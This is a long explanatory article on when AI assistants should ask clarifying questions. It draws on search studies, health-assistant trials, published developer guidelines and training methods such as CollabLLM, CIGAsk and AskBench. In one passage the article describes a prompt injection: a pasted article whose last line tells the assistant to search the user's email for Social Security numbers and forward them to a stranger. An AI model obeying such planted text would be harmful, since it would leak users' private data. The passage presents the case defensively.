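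MIMICS also shows that users may ignore a question that reviewers rate highly. Trained reviewers gave "What would you like to know about...?" an average of 1.94 out of 2 for quality, but its average click score was only 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 10. "What ... are you looking for?" had a lower quality rating, 1.68, but a higher click score, 1.73. A developer who has reviewers grade an assistant's questions should also check whether users answer them.

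Lists of options usually left something out. When reviewers judged whole panels for about 2,000 searches, they rated only 6.4% "good" and most of the rest "fair", mainly because they could think of a meaning that the options didn't cover. Sometimes nearly all the clicks went to one option. When Bing asked which version of Windows people were looking for, "Windows 10" got more than ten times as many clicks as the other versions. When one version is that much more likely, an assistant should usually answer for it and say which version it assumed.

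### Good and bad questions in controlled searches

Controlled studies can separate the effect of a question from the effect of who chooses to click on it. In *Users Meet Clarifying Questions*, Zou, Aliannejadi and colleagues (2023) found that high-quality questions improved people's searches and satisfaction, while poor and middling ones did harm. They suggest that people may be better off with no question than with a middling one.

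A follow-up with 89 people, Zou, Sun and colleagues, in *Asking Clarifying Questions*, tested what happens when good and bad questions follow one another. In one task, participants were planning a holiday in Bellevue, Washington. The researchers wrote questions at three levels of quality:

- **Low:** "What would you like to know about Bellevue Hospital Center in New York?"
- **Middling:** "Do you need information about Bellevue in Nebraska?", with "No, Bellevue in Washington" as one of the answers.
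- **High:** "Which Bellevue are you interested in?", with five places to choose from.

People clicked on an answer to 26% of the low-quality questions, 66% of the medium-quality ones and 63% of the high-quality ones. The medium-quality question is based on a wrong guess, but its second answer still takes the user to the right city. The low-quality question gives the user no way to correct the mistake.

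| Questions during the session | Satisfaction (1–5) |
|---|---|
| None | 3.33 |
| A low-quality question, later another | 2.97 |
| A low-quality question, later a high-quality one | 3.04 |
| A high-quality question, later a low-quality one | 3.28 |
| A high-quality question, later another | 3.33 |

Users who were asked good questions were only as satisfied as those who were asked nothing, and users who were asked bad ones were less satisfied. A bad first question also hurt later searches, even when the next question was good. After a good question, users found an average of 0.65 relevant pages per search if the previous question had also been good, but 0.32 if it had been bad. Results varied widely between people, so these averages are rough.

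The comparison with asking no questions is less reliable than the comparison between good and bad questions, because only sessions with at least two questions could fall into the last four rows, and people who search longer may be having more trouble. As in ConvAI3, the search engine just added the chosen answer to the query, so the gain from a good question is probably larger with a current assistant.

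### Google's health assistant that asks for context

*Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google developed Wayfinding AI, an experimental assistant that asks people for details about their health questions. The project included four studies with 163 participants, who asked about their own concerns, such as rib pain, migraines or a child's fussiness.

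In the first study, ten people tried a version that asked questions for several turns before answering. All ten answered its questions, and eight preferred it to a version that answered immediately. One said it felt more like talking to a doctor.

In the second study, only one person in ten directly answered the assistant's questions. The assistant's replies had become longer, and its questions appeared sometimes at the end and sometimes in the middle. Many participants skimmed the text and didn't notice the questions, or didn't think they needed to reply. One took them for "rhetorical questions to consider". But people said they liked the long answers, so shortening them would have removed something they valued.

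The team then tried putting the questions in a consistent place. One layout had them below the answer, and another put the conversation on the left and the answer on the right. Six people preferred the two-column layout, four preferred the single column, and one had no preference. Everyone wanted the answer visible from the start instead of behind a button.

For the final study, 130 people used both the two-column Wayfinding AI and an ordinary chatbot based on Gemini 2.5 Flash, in random order, for at least three minutes each. *Towards better health conversations* (Schaekermann and Sayres, 2025), Google's own account, reports that in each turn Wayfinding AI asked up to three questions, gave its best answer so far, and explained how the user's latest reply had changed that answer. The ordinary chatbot's first reply contained no question in 90% of conversations.

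When people compared Wayfinding AI directly with the other system, they preferred it for its helpfulness, the relevance of its questions, how well it understood their goal, and how well it fitted the conversation to their situation. They had no clear preference on ease of use, efficiency, or which one they would use next time, so people can appreciate being asked questions without wanting them every time.

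| Average number of turns | Wayfinding AI | Ordinary chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 4.51 | 3.69 |
| What is causing my symptoms? | 4.96 | 3.29 |
| Other health questions | 3.43 | 4.44 |

Conversations were longer overall only because those about the cause of symptoms were longer. Conversations about other topics, such as diets or vaccines, were shorter, though chance could explain that difference. The figures come from the roughly 115 people per assistant who chose to share their conversations.

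Google changed the questions and the layout at once, so the study can't show how much each contributed to the preference. It also measured what people thought of the answers, not whether the answers were right.

### Whether the answers are more accurate

*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) tested accuracy in a much larger experiment, which randomly assigned 13,917 users of the Fitbit health app to one of five assistants, all built on Gemini. One let the user lead the conversation. Two asked the questions that medical students learn to ask, such as when the pain started and what makes it worse. The last two chose their own questions. One of these gave a provisional list of possible causes at every turn, and the other gave its list only at the end.

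About 1,200 participants reported a diagnosis from a doctor or other health professional. The researchers counted an assistant as right if that diagnosis was among its five suggestions. The four assistants that asked questions were 27.57% more accurate on average than the one that let the user lead, and each of the four was more accurate than it. The standard medical questions led to the right diagnosis in 77.5% of cases, and the assistants' own questions in 72.1%, a difference that could be due to chance.

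The assistant that gave provisional answers and the one that waited until the end to answer both did better than the user-led version. An assistant can therefore give people something useful at every turn without losing the benefit of asking questions.

The results cover only the 13,917 people who completed at least one conversation, out of some 40,000 who enrolled. Participants also reported their own diagnoses, some of which may have been wrong. Even so, this is the best evidence that questions help real users get a better answer, at least when they are describing symptoms.

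### People check less after answering questions

Questions can also make people too trusting. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (*Is That Clear?*, 2026) had 180 people use an assistant for everyday decisions, such as buying a smart lock or planning a trip to New York. Half got a recommendation immediately. The other half first answered two questions, each with two options that spelled out a benefit and a drawback. Each person saw three recommendations, two of which broke a requirement stated at the start.

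| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent reading the recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted a sound recommendation unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a flawed recommendation unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Satisfaction (1–7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Felt a need to double-check (1–7) | 5.7 | 5.1 |

Participants rated the questions about 8 out of 10 for usefulness and said they took little effort to answer. They also asked for fewer changes based on personal taste, which suggests that the questions had already identified their preferences. But they accepted more bad recommendations as well as more good ones.

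The effect was strongest when the mistake was in a part the assistant had asked about. People accepted 60% of those recommendations, compared with 43% when the mistake was elsewhere. For example, the assistant might ask whether the user wanted to install the lock themselves, then recommend one that suited their answer but would arrive in two weeks, when the user needed it within one. Having settled how to install the lock, users apparently felt that installation was dealt with.

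The experiment can't separate the effect of being asked a question from the effect of a recommendation that matched the user's stated taste. Participants also didn't have to buy or use the lock, and people might check more carefully when spending their own money. But the finding is a good reason for an assistant to recheck every earlier requirement after the user replies, especially those related to its question. Zheng and colleagues suggest doing this and showing the user which requirements the assistant has checked, but they tested neither idea.

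### What makes a good question

Most advice on wording goes further than these studies do. The table separates what they tested from what is only design custom.

| Feature | Support in these studies |
|---|---|
| Fits this particular request | Tested. Such questions got more clicks in Bing, and relevant questions beat irrelevant ones in controlled searches. |
| Appears where the user will see it | Partly tested, in small interview studies |
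| Comes with a partial answer | Tested only as part of larger designs, which worked well |
| Offers a few concrete options | The number of options made little difference in Bing. Nobody compared options with an open question. |
| Leaves room for another reply | Custom, though reviewers found that most lists missed something |
| Asks one thing at a time | Custom. Wayfinding AI asked up to three questions per turn. |
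| Gives a reason for asking | Custom |
| Names a default if the user skips it | Custom |

Giving a reason for the question and offering a default are untested, but there are sensible arguments for both. A reason helps the user judge whether the question is worth answering and give the right kind of detail. A default works like a stated assumption, so the user can skip the question and know what the assistant will do. Each should take no more than a short sentence, because the amount of reading made people miss questions in Google's second study.

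A common fault is to repeat the request back to the user. If someone asks "When is my tax return due?", an assistant might reply:

> What would you like to know about your tax return?

The user has just said. A better version is:

> The deadline depends on the country. For an individual in the United States, it's normally April 15. Do you file there or somewhere else?

American users can stop reading at this point. Other users know why the assistant is asking and can answer in one word. A list of options would not help much here because there are too many countries.

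Another fault is to bundle several demands together, as in this reply to someone who wants help choosing a laptop:

> Could you tell me your budget, preferred screen size and operating system, how much storage you need, and what you'll be using it for?

The user has to make five decisions before getting any help, and may not know how much storage they need. The assistant could start with the one that affects most of the others:

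> Will you mainly use it for documents and video calls, editing photos or video, games, or something else? That determines how powerful it needs to be. If you're not sure, I'll start with laptops for everyday work.

It can then show a few models at different prices, which lets the user react to real prices instead of inventing a budget.

Asking one thing at a time can be slow, though. When the task clearly needs two details, such as the address and time for a taxi, the assistant should ask for both in one message but as separate questions, so the user can see what each one is asking for. Sayres and colleagues cite earlier research in which people found double questions harder to answer concisely.

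The order of the options also matters slightly. When Bing showed two options, moving an answer to the left raised its click rate in 56% of comparisons. Longer answers also attracted more clicks. An assistant should keep its options similar in length and put the most likely one first, so that a hurried choice does the least harm.

### Users for whom questions work badly

Some users don't know the answer to a question but give one anyway. In *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems* (2020), people looked for a particular product by answering a system's questions. They answered 11–21 questions on average, and 12–17% of their answers contradicted the product's description. Most found the system helpful, but some gave up because they were tired or the questions were irrelevant.

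An assistant should treat a user's reply as good evidence but not as certain. It can include "I'm not sure" among the options and, if the user picks it, look the detail up or continue with a default. Rewording the question will rarely help. If a reply conflicts with a record, the assistant should mention the conflict before acting on either.

Users may know something relevant without realizing they should mention it. The people Google interviewed often struggled to describe their health problems, and one said they would "just kind of like throw all the words in there". Someone with a headache may not think to say that it started after a change of medication, but can easily answer when asked. Questions work very well for such users, which may be why they improved the diagnoses so much.

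Other users know the facts but not the terms. An American with a small business may not know whether it is a "sole proprietorship" or a "partnership", which have different tax deadlines. The assistant could instead ask for the form number at the top of last year's return and work out the answer from that, since a 1040 is an individual return and a 1065 is a partnership return.

Some users want a quick answer. In Google's second study, those who preferred the ordinary chatbot tended to have conversations of only one or two turns, and said their requests didn't need narrowing down. Bing's users were also about half as likely to click on the panel when a search term had several distinct meanings as when it had one meaning with several aspects. Zamani and colleagues suggest that the top result often covered the meaning most people wanted, so they went straight to it. For these users, the answer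 should come first and the question should be easy to ignore.

The survey *Conversational Information Seeking* (2022) points out that people can skip a question on a web page and go to the results, but may be unable to do so when the system only speaks. A voice assistant should therefore ask less often, and give its best answer before asking any question that isn't essential.

### Clarifying questions and closing offers

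Many assistants end their replies with an offer, such as "Would you like me to add the deadline to your calendar?" An offer looks like a clarifying question, but it proposes another task instead of asking for information that could change the present answer. A user who ignores the offer still has a complete answer.

Zamani and colleagues make a similar distinction for search engines, between clarifying what the user meant by the current search and suggesting what to search for next. The two can overlap in practice. When people used Bing's panel, they clicked on more than one answer 7.3% of the time, perhaps because they were exploring the subject rather than choosing between meanings.

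Some closing lines ask for information the assistant needs but make a reply sound optional. When a participant in Google's final study asked for help planning workouts, the ordinary chatbot ended with "Let me know what you're aiming for, and we can build from there!" The chatbot needed to ask about the user's goal because it could change the whole plan. Asking "Do you mainly want to lose weight, get stronger or improve your stamina?" would make it clear what to say.

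None of these studies tested closing offers. Users who see an offer after every answer may learn to skip the last line and then miss a real question there. An assistant can reduce that risk by offering a next step only when that step is likely to be useful, and by never putting an offer after a question it needs the user to answer.

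## What developers instruct their assistants to do

Whether an assistant asks the user a question depends partly on its training and partly on written instructions. OpenAI describes the behaviour it wants in a public document called the Model Spec. Anthropic sets out Claude's general values in a constitution and publishes the system prompts for its chat apps, which are the instructions the model receives at the start of every conversation. Both companies want their models to attempt most unclear requests before asking for clarification, but they make different exceptions.

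These documents describe how a developer wants its models to behave, which may differ from how they do behave. OpenAI describes the Spec as partly a target for training and testing its models.

### OpenAI's default for an unclear request

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 27, 2025) has a guideline on when to state assumptions and when to ask. The assistant should weigh how serious a wrong assumption would be against the inconvenience of a question, much as in the two-reading rule. It should first try to fill the gap from the conversation, the user's files or the web, and ask only if it is still unsure. It should then "take a stab" at the request and tell the user what information would improve the result, unless a wrong assumption would be too serious or the task is too ambiguous.

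Under the same guideline, the assistant should often replace a trivial question with an assumption that the user can correct. Under a separate rule, it should assume that users want roughly what an average, reasonable person would want, which removes the need for many small questions. OpenAI also wants the assistant to ask and do preliminary work at the same time where it can. Wang and colleagues' model supports the same arrangement for agents with other work to do.

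OpenAI updated the Spec in August 2026 to clarify how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises, according to its *Model Release Notes*. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes a larger revision on October 29, 2026, which reorganised the guidance around five values, the first of which is faithfulness to human intent. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) mentions a new subsection on using conversations and memories to work out what people intend and prefer.

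In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compares the old and new versions and finds them similar in philosophy and practice. The general approach to asking the user has therefore probably survived, although individual rules and examples may have changed. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they give little help with difficult cases.

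### Rochester, the Giants and a Valentine's card

The October 2025 edition does include some difficult cases.

| Request | What OpenAI wants the assistant to do |
|---|---|
| Popular colleges in Rochester | Answer for Rochester, New York, and mention that the user may have meant another Rochester |
| The roster of the Giants | Ask which of three teams the user means, or answer for San Francisco if stored memories show that the user is a fan |
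| Help with a Valentine's card for a husband | Ask about the tone and about special memories |
| Translate Python code into JavaScript and output only code | Assume that the code will run in Node.js, and note this in a comment |
| What is this pill for? (with a blurry photo) | Ask for the name of the medicine |

The first two requests are both ambiguous, but OpenAI counts asking as a mistake for Rochester and guessing without context as a mistake for the Giants. The two-reading rule may explain why. Rochester, New York, is larger than Rochester, Minnesota, and has better-known colleges, so the guess is probably right, and a user who meant Minnesota will immediately notice the words "New York". "Giants" could mean a team in San Francisco, New York or Tokyo, and none is clearly the most likely. A roster also has dozens of names, so listing all three would give the user a lot to read.

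The Valentine's card example is less convincing. OpenAI says the assistant should ask first because a completely generic card wouldn't advance the conversation. But the assistant could write four lines and then ask for a memory to add, which would also help a user who can't describe the tone they want. The model reply asks about the tone, any special memories and the husband's qualities all at once, which is a lot to answer before seeing any of the card.

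The JavaScript example concerns developers who feed a model's replies straight into other software, which expects an exact format. If the model replied "What runtime environment will the code be executed in?", the software would try to run that sentence as code. The model can instead state its assumption in a code comment without breaking the program.

The assistant often can't tell whether anyone is there to answer. OpenAI acknowledges that when developers use the model through its API, which lets them build it into their own products, the assistant can't detect whether there is a user separate from the developer. It has to infer this from the instructions, and "output only code" is a strong clue.

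### "Clean up my desktop"

One risk OpenAI lists is that a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files, when the user probably wanted a tidier screen. To prevent this, OpenAI wants the assistant to work out which actions depend on its assumptions about the user's goals, and to ask where appropriate. Sorting the files into folders is fairly safe on most readings of the request, and the user can undo it, but deleting them is right on only one reading, so the assistant should ask before doing that.

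In a longer example in the Spec, the user makes a more specific request, asking the assistant to unsubscribe them from newsletters they don't read and delete old promotional emails from the last six months. OpenAI wants the assistant to offer to list the newsletters first and to archive the emails instead of deleting them. The assistant has to decide which emails count as promotional, and archiving lets the user recover any that it misjudges. Some users will find this tiresome because they explicitly asked for deletion.

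For a larger task, the assistant can confirm several assumptions with one question. OpenAI gives an example of a good reply to a user who wants a business trip to London planned and booked. The assistant proposes non-stop flights, three nights near Canary Wharf, a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour deadline, then asks whether this is right. The user had not mentioned the budget or non-stop flights. Once the user confirms, the assistant can book without checking each step. OpenAI warns that repeated confirmations for trivial actions can teach people to approve everything automatically.

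Sometimes an assistant is unsure who wrote an instruction. In another example, a user pastes in an article on productivity and asks for a summary to send to colleagues. The last line of the pasted text asks the assistant to search the user's email for "SSN" (Social Security number) and forward any matches to a stranger. The assistant should write the summary, not search or forward any email, and ask whether the user intended the instruction in the last line.

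### Anthropic's prompts for Claude

Anthropic discouraged clarifying questions more firmly in its April 16, 2026 instructions for Claude Opus 4.7, published in *System Prompts*. If a request leaves out minor details, Anthropic wrote, people typically want an attempt now, "not to be interviewed first". It told Claude to ask at the start only if it can't answer at all without the missing information, for example because the user refers to an attachment that isn't there.

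Claude should also use its tools before asking, by searching, checking the calendar or looking up the user's location itself instead of having the user do it. Before telling someone it has no access to their calendar or files, it should check whether a suitable tool is available. Once it has started a task, it should finish it, searching again if the first results don't answer the question.

This rule is weak because an assistant can answer almost any request by guessing. It could guess that the user wants the usual restaurant for two people at seven o'clock, and book it without asking. The restriction to "minor details" should prevent that, but Anthropic gave no test for which details are minor. The harm from a wrong guess would be a better test than whether an answer is possible.

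The section is missing from two later prompts, the September 1 prompt in Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) and the November 9 prompt in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026). Both keep a single sentence telling Claude to try to address even an ambiguous query before asking for clarification. The November prompt adds that Claude should avoid asking more than one question per reply.

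| | OpenAI, October 2025 | Anthropic, April 2026 | Anthropic, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary unclear request | Attempt it and state assumptions | Attempt it | Try to address it before asking |
| Reason to ask first | A wrong assumption would cost too much, or the task is too ambiguous | Claude can't answer without the detail | The user wants a dose for a child and gives neither age nor weight |
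| Detail that a tool could find | Look first | Look first | No general rule |
| Questions per reply | No fixed limit | Preferably one | Preferably one |

The shorter wording may not mean that Anthropic changed its mind, because the prompts are for different models and the newer ones may need less instruction. Anthropic also doesn't publish all of its instructions. Simon Willison, a software developer who follows these prompts, notes that the published versions omit the tool descriptions the model receives. When Willison asked Claude about another missing passage, it replied that the application adds further instructions, including guidelines for web search, depending on which features are switched on. A model's account of its own instructions can be wrong, but this one fits the gaps in the published text.

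### A rule for children's medicine

The Anthropic prompt of November 9 has one detailed exception to attempting first. It applies when someone who isn't asking as a health professional states that an over-the-counter medicine is for a child. The right dose depends on the product and the child's weight, and a small error can harm an infant or toddler. Claude should proceed as follows:

1. If the user has given neither the child's age nor weight, ask for both.
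2. If web search is available, find the product's label and check it against an official copy.
3. Give the dose on the label for that age and weight, along with any instruction to consult a doctor.
4. If Claude can't search or can't find the label, give no figure from memory, and refer the user to the label's dosing chart, a pharmacist or the child's doctor.

Claude gets the child's weight from the parent, the only one who knows it, and the dose from the label. If it can't read the label, it doesn't give a dose. The rule applies however confident Claude is, which is sensible because models are often confident and wrong. But a parent using Claude without web search gets no dose even when the model could have given the right one.

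### When to search

Anthropic's published prompts mostly cover what Claude should do when it can't search. The November prompt puts Claude's knowledge cutoff at the end of May 2026. If a user asks about something that may have changed since then, such as who holds an office, the prompt tells Claude to give its latest information, warn that it may be outdated, and point the user to web search. The September prompt also tells Claude to admit that it doesn't know, instead of guessing, when it has no real basis for a name, figure or other fact.

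Diffchecker's *claude-opus-4.8 and claude-fable-5 claude.ai system prompt diff*, an unofficial comparison of two prompts, contains a stricter rule that requires Claude to search before answering any factual question about the present-day world, however confident it is. If the text is authentic, the rule addresses the problem that Claude can be confident about a fact that is out of date. But some of those searches would be wasted, because many facts about the present day, such as the capital of France, hardly ever change.

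OpenAI leaves more to the model's judgement. It ranks a confident right answer first, then a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and, last, a confident wrong one. One example is MD5 hashes, strings of characters that a program computes from a piece of text. The model can give the hash of "hello" from memory because it appears all over the web, but the hash of "gremlin" doesn't, so a model with no tool for computing it should recommend one.

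In another example, a user asks for the population of Paraguay. OpenAI wants the assistant to search and report an estimate of 6,972,807 for January 2025. It marks the 2022 census figure of 6,109,644 as a mistake because that figure is probably out of date. But Paraguay's population can't have grown by 14% in little more than two years, so the two sources must give different populations even for the same year. A careful answer would mention both figures.

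### Rules built into the product

Developers can build requests for approval into the product instead of relying on the model to decide when to ask. In November 2026 OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Wallet, which lets its shopping agents pay for things. According to OpenAI's release notes, the user reviews the seller, items, total and card before each payment, then approves it with a fingerprint or face scan. The agent can't skip this step, even if it is confident. Claude Code's requests for permission serve a similar purpose. Anthropic's chat prompts contain no general rule about irreversible actions, so Claude's caution about them must come from its training, unpublished instructions or the product.

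Other features let users correct an assumption without answering a question. GPT-5.4 Thinking, released in March 2026, can show a plan at the start of its response, and the user can redirect it while it works. OpenAI says this helps users get a better result in fewer turns. Users don't have to answer questions about parts of the plan that are already right, but the feature helps only those who read the plan. If the user may leave as soon as the work begins, it is safer to ask beforehand through a question tool like those in Claude Code and Codex.

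OpenAI's March 2026 update to GPT-5.3 Instant also reduced teaser phrases in closing offers, such as "If you want…". This could make a real question at the end of a reply easier to notice.

### Acting first or asking first

The best argument for acting first is that most ordinary requests have a likely reading, and a wrong guess is usually easy to correct. If the assistant assumes Rochester means the city in New York, a user who meant another Rochester loses a few seconds, while asking would delay everyone who meant New York. Answering first also matters because users may overlook a question, as many did with Google's health assistant, and they will still have a useful answer.

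Asking first is better when the attempt takes a lot of work, as with a long report, or when the user is unlikely to notice a mistake or volunteer a missing detail, as when they ask about symptoms. Acting first also depends on the model identifying which guesses are risky, and Su and Cardie's models were poor even at detecting ambiguity.

Both companies' default is therefore reasonable for chat, where most attempts are short, but less suited to long tasks. OpenAI's London example handles long tasks better, because the assistant proposes its assumptions before it spends anything. Anthropic's instruction to see a task through could discourage Claude from checking with the user if a doubt arises halfway, although it is mainly meant to stop Claude from giving up early or handing work back to the user.

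A sentence in a prompt also has limited power. DiscoBench's warning about ambiguity raised agents' accuracy only slightly.

### When an operator forbids questions

A developer building a product on someone else's model may have good reason to instruct it to "never ask questions", because users may be away or the software may be unable to display a question. OpenAI ranks instructions by authority and puts its advice on clarifying questions in the lowest rank, so developers can override it. Its rules on staying within an agreed scope and limiting side effects are in the highest rank, which no developer or user can override.

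Suppose a law firm's assistant works through requests overnight, with the instruction "never ask questions". A lawyer asks it to summarize the Henderson contract, and the files contain one version from 2024 and another from 2026. The assistant would normally consider asking which one the lawyer means, but under this instruction it should summarize the 2026 version, give its date at the top and mention that an earlier version exists.

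If the lawyer had asked the assistant to permanently delete the Henderson contract, the same guess would be reckless. The operator's instruction keeps the assistant from asking which version to delete, but doesn't make it more likely to pick the right one. The assistant should delete neither and report that it found two versions, with their dates and locations, so the lawyer can choose in the morning. Guessing would be better only if a night's delay were worse than the risk of deleting the wrong file.

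The operator could avoid the problem with a more precise instruction, such as "Don't stop to ask. If you are unsure about a step that can't be undone, skip it and report it." This matters especially for businesses that build on Claude, because Anthropic applies its published prompts only to its own website and mobile apps. Developers who use the API have to write any such rules from scratch.

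## Training and testing assistants to choose well

Instructions about asking have limited effect if training has taught a model to answer at once. Developers commonly finish a chat model's training with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters compare several replies to the same conversation, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that models seldom ask because raters judge each reply without seeing how the conversation continues.

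Suppose ten raters are judging replies to "Who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*?" Six have the 1947 film in mind and four the 1994 remake. "Edmund Gwenn" satisfies the first six. "Which version do you mean?" gives nobody an answer, so the raters may well rank it last. If they could reply and read the model's next message, asking would satisfy all ten, provided the model knows both casts.

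Some evidence supports this explanation. *STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken et al., 2024) cites earlier research that linked this kind of training to fewer follow-up questions. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley et al., 2025) gives an example in which a user wants code that splits a text file into words. One reply is a program that also strips out punctuation and common words, which the user never requested. The other asks about the user's requirements first. A language model rated the program as the more helpful reply. When the researchers instead scored the conversations that followed each reply, the question scored much higher.

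### Judging a reply by what follows

Zhang, Knox and Choi let the conversation run for one more exchange before rating the reply. They used simulated users, one for each answer that human annotators had given to a question. To train a model to choose between asking and answering, they did the following:

1. The model writes six possible clarifying questions and one direct answer.
2. Each simulated user replies to each question according to the answer they want.
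3. The model answers again after each reply.
4. A program ranks the questions and the direct answer by how many users got what they wanted. The direct answer wins ties.

The model then trains on pairs of better and worse replies. The researchers also trained versions that always ask, for which they ranked only the questions. They tested three small models on 1,960 AmbigQA questions. They scored the answers out of 100 for how well they matched what the users wanted.

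| Method | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always ask, trained only on example questions | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always ask, with questions rated on their own | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always ask, with questions rated by the answers that followed | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Choose whether to ask | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

Rating clarifying questions by their results beat rating the questions alone by 4.4 to 5.6 points. However, the method taught models what to ask much better than when to ask. The Llama 2 version that could choose whether to ask did so for about 56% of users' questions. Its choices matched people's labels of "ambiguous" and "clear" 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% expected from asking equally often at random.

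Always asking also raised Llama 2's score on unambiguous questions from 25.4 to 38.3, which is suspicious because those questions needed no clarification. The simulated user knew the right answer, and the researchers removed only replies that contained it word for word, so the remaining replies may have hinted at it.

STaR-GATE applies the same idea to open-ended requests, such as how to prepare for a job interview. GPT-4 reads the profile of an invented person and writes an ideal reply for them. The model in training doesn't see the profile, but asks up to three questions of another model that plays the person. It then trains on whichever of ten such conversations makes the ideal reply most probable. After two rounds, GPT-4 preferred the trained model's replies to the original model's in 72% of comparisons.

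Two variations of STaR-GATE failed. A model trained only on the questions stopped answering and kept asking. A model trained on GPT-4's ideal replies began to make up details about users, because those replies used facts from the profile that had never come up in conversation. Training the model on its own questions and replies avoided both problems. The program set the number of questions in each conversation, so STaR-GATE didn't teach the model when to ask either.

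CollabLLM looks further ahead and counts the user's effort. To score a reply, a simulated user continues the conversation for a few turns, and the program averages this result over several continuations:

reward = success at the task + engagement − min(λ × number of tokens, 1)

A language model rates engagement from 0 to 1, and λ sets the penalty for long conversations. Llama-3.1-8B trained this way solved 16.5% of maths problems and 13.0% of coding problems, compared with 12.5% and 11.0% for the same model when it was only instructed to ask questions. Its conversations were also shorter. On another test, it asked a question in response to 53% of ambiguous questions, compared with 15% for GPT-4o, but it also did so for about 28% of clear ones, compared with 4%.

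Unlike the other two projects, CollabLLM included a study with real users. In it, 201 people wrote a blog post, story or personal statement with CollabLLM, the original model, or a model instructed to ask questions. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with CollabLLM, and people finished 10.4% faster than with the original model and 15.6% faster than with the model instructed to ask. Some complained that CollabLLM asked for information they had already given. Everyone had to continue for at least eight turns, so the study can't show whether CollabLLM suits people who want a quick answer.

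### Scoring each question separately in CIGAsk

When training scores only the final answer, a useless question earns full credit if the model then guesses right. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, present CIGAsk, which scores each question by comparing the conversation with and without the user's reply:

gain = ln P(right answer, with the reply) − ln P(right answer, without the reply)

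A frozen copy of the model supplies the probabilities. If it gives the right answer a 20% probability without the reply and 60% with it, the gain is ln 3, or about 1.1. The gain is close to zero if the reply only repeats the original question, and negative if the reply misleads the model.

The full reward adds the accuracy of the final answer, 0.3 times the gain from each question, and a bonus or penalty for the decision to ask:

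| | Model asks | Model doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous request | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear request | −0.3 | 0 |

The main data came from PACIFIC, a set of questions about companies' financial reports, with 15,087 for training and 1,952 for testing. About 16% are ambiguous. In one, the user asks for an "operating loss carryforward" without giving the year, and the table covers 2018 and 2019. A model given only instructions asked "Could you provide more context?", got back a rephrased version of the question, and answered wrongly. CIGAsk asked which period the user meant and then answered correctly.

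The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with GPT-4o simulating the user. The accuracy scores are F1 scores, which here measure the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one.

| Method | Accuracy | Asked: ambiguous | Asked: clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0.312 | 0% | 0% |
| Always ask | 0.177 | 100% | 100% |
| Instructions to ask when needed (ReAct) | 0.481 | 33% | 41% |
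| Training on example conversations | 0.581 | 0% | 0% |
| CIGAsk | 0.795 | 87% | 26% |

When the researchers removed the bonus for the decision from the reward, the model asked about only 17% of ambiguous requests. When they instead removed the reward for the gain from each question, it still asked about 76% of them, but accuracy after a question fell from 0.768 to 0.700. The copy of the model that measures this gain also needs to stay frozen, because overall accuracy fell to 0.607 when they used the changing model instead. They ran each version only once, so small differences may be due to chance.

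Asking about 26% of clear requests would make most of CIGAsk's questions needless, because most requests are clear. With 84 clear requests in every hundred, it would ask about 22 of them and about 14 ambiguous ones, so about 60% of its questions would be needless. The same method did much better with Gemma 2 9B, asking about 81% of ambiguous requests and only 3% of clear ones, so about one question in six would be needless. Its accuracy of 0.774 was lower than the Qwen version's, so a developer who compared only accuracy would pick the Qwen version, even though the Gemma version would ask far fewer needless questions.

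The bonus also requires training data in which people have labelled each request as ambiguous or clear. What the model learns may not carry over to other kinds of request. After training on financial questions, CIGAsk asked clarifying questions about 9.4% of a sample from NQ-Open, a collection of Google queries. Li, Wu and Meng treat this low rate as appropriate restraint. But Zhang, Knox and Choi report that annotators found about 56% of NQ-Open's questions ambiguous, so CIGAsk may have missed many ambiguous questions.

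### AskBench and its checklists

*When and What to Ask* (Zhao, Fang and Cheng, 2026) grades an assistant's questions against a checklist of what is missing from the request. Its test, AskBench, has 400 requests with missing details and 400 with false claims. A language model made them from existing exam and reasoning questions. One original question describes a 65-year-old man with diabetes, high blood pressure and acute chest pain, and asks for a diagnosis from his heart tracing. The altered version mentions only "a patient" with chest pain. Its checklist contains the patient's age and medical history, how suddenly the pain began, and what the tracing shows.

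The researchers also used such checklists to train a model by reinforcement learning. A larger model, Qwen3-30B, plays the user, checks which items each question covers, and gives these rewards:

| What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Answers when it should still be asking | −2.0 |
| Asks about nothing on the checklist | −0.8 |
| Asks about some of the items | 0.8 |
| Asks about all of the items | 1.0 |
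| Gives a right final answer | 1.0 |
| Gives a wrong final answer | −1.0 |
| Is still asking on the last turn | −2.0 |

The training requests came from separate collections of maths and medical questions. The next table covers the AskBench requests with missing details. Each model had three turns and had to answer by the third.

| Model | Right answers | Got every missing detail before answering | Asked again after getting them all |
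|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33.2% | 21.4% | 0.3% |
| Instruction to ask first | 49.1% | 50.3% | 2.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B with checklist training | 61.5% | 67.9% | 3.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.5% | 11.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.7% | 12.4% | 0% |

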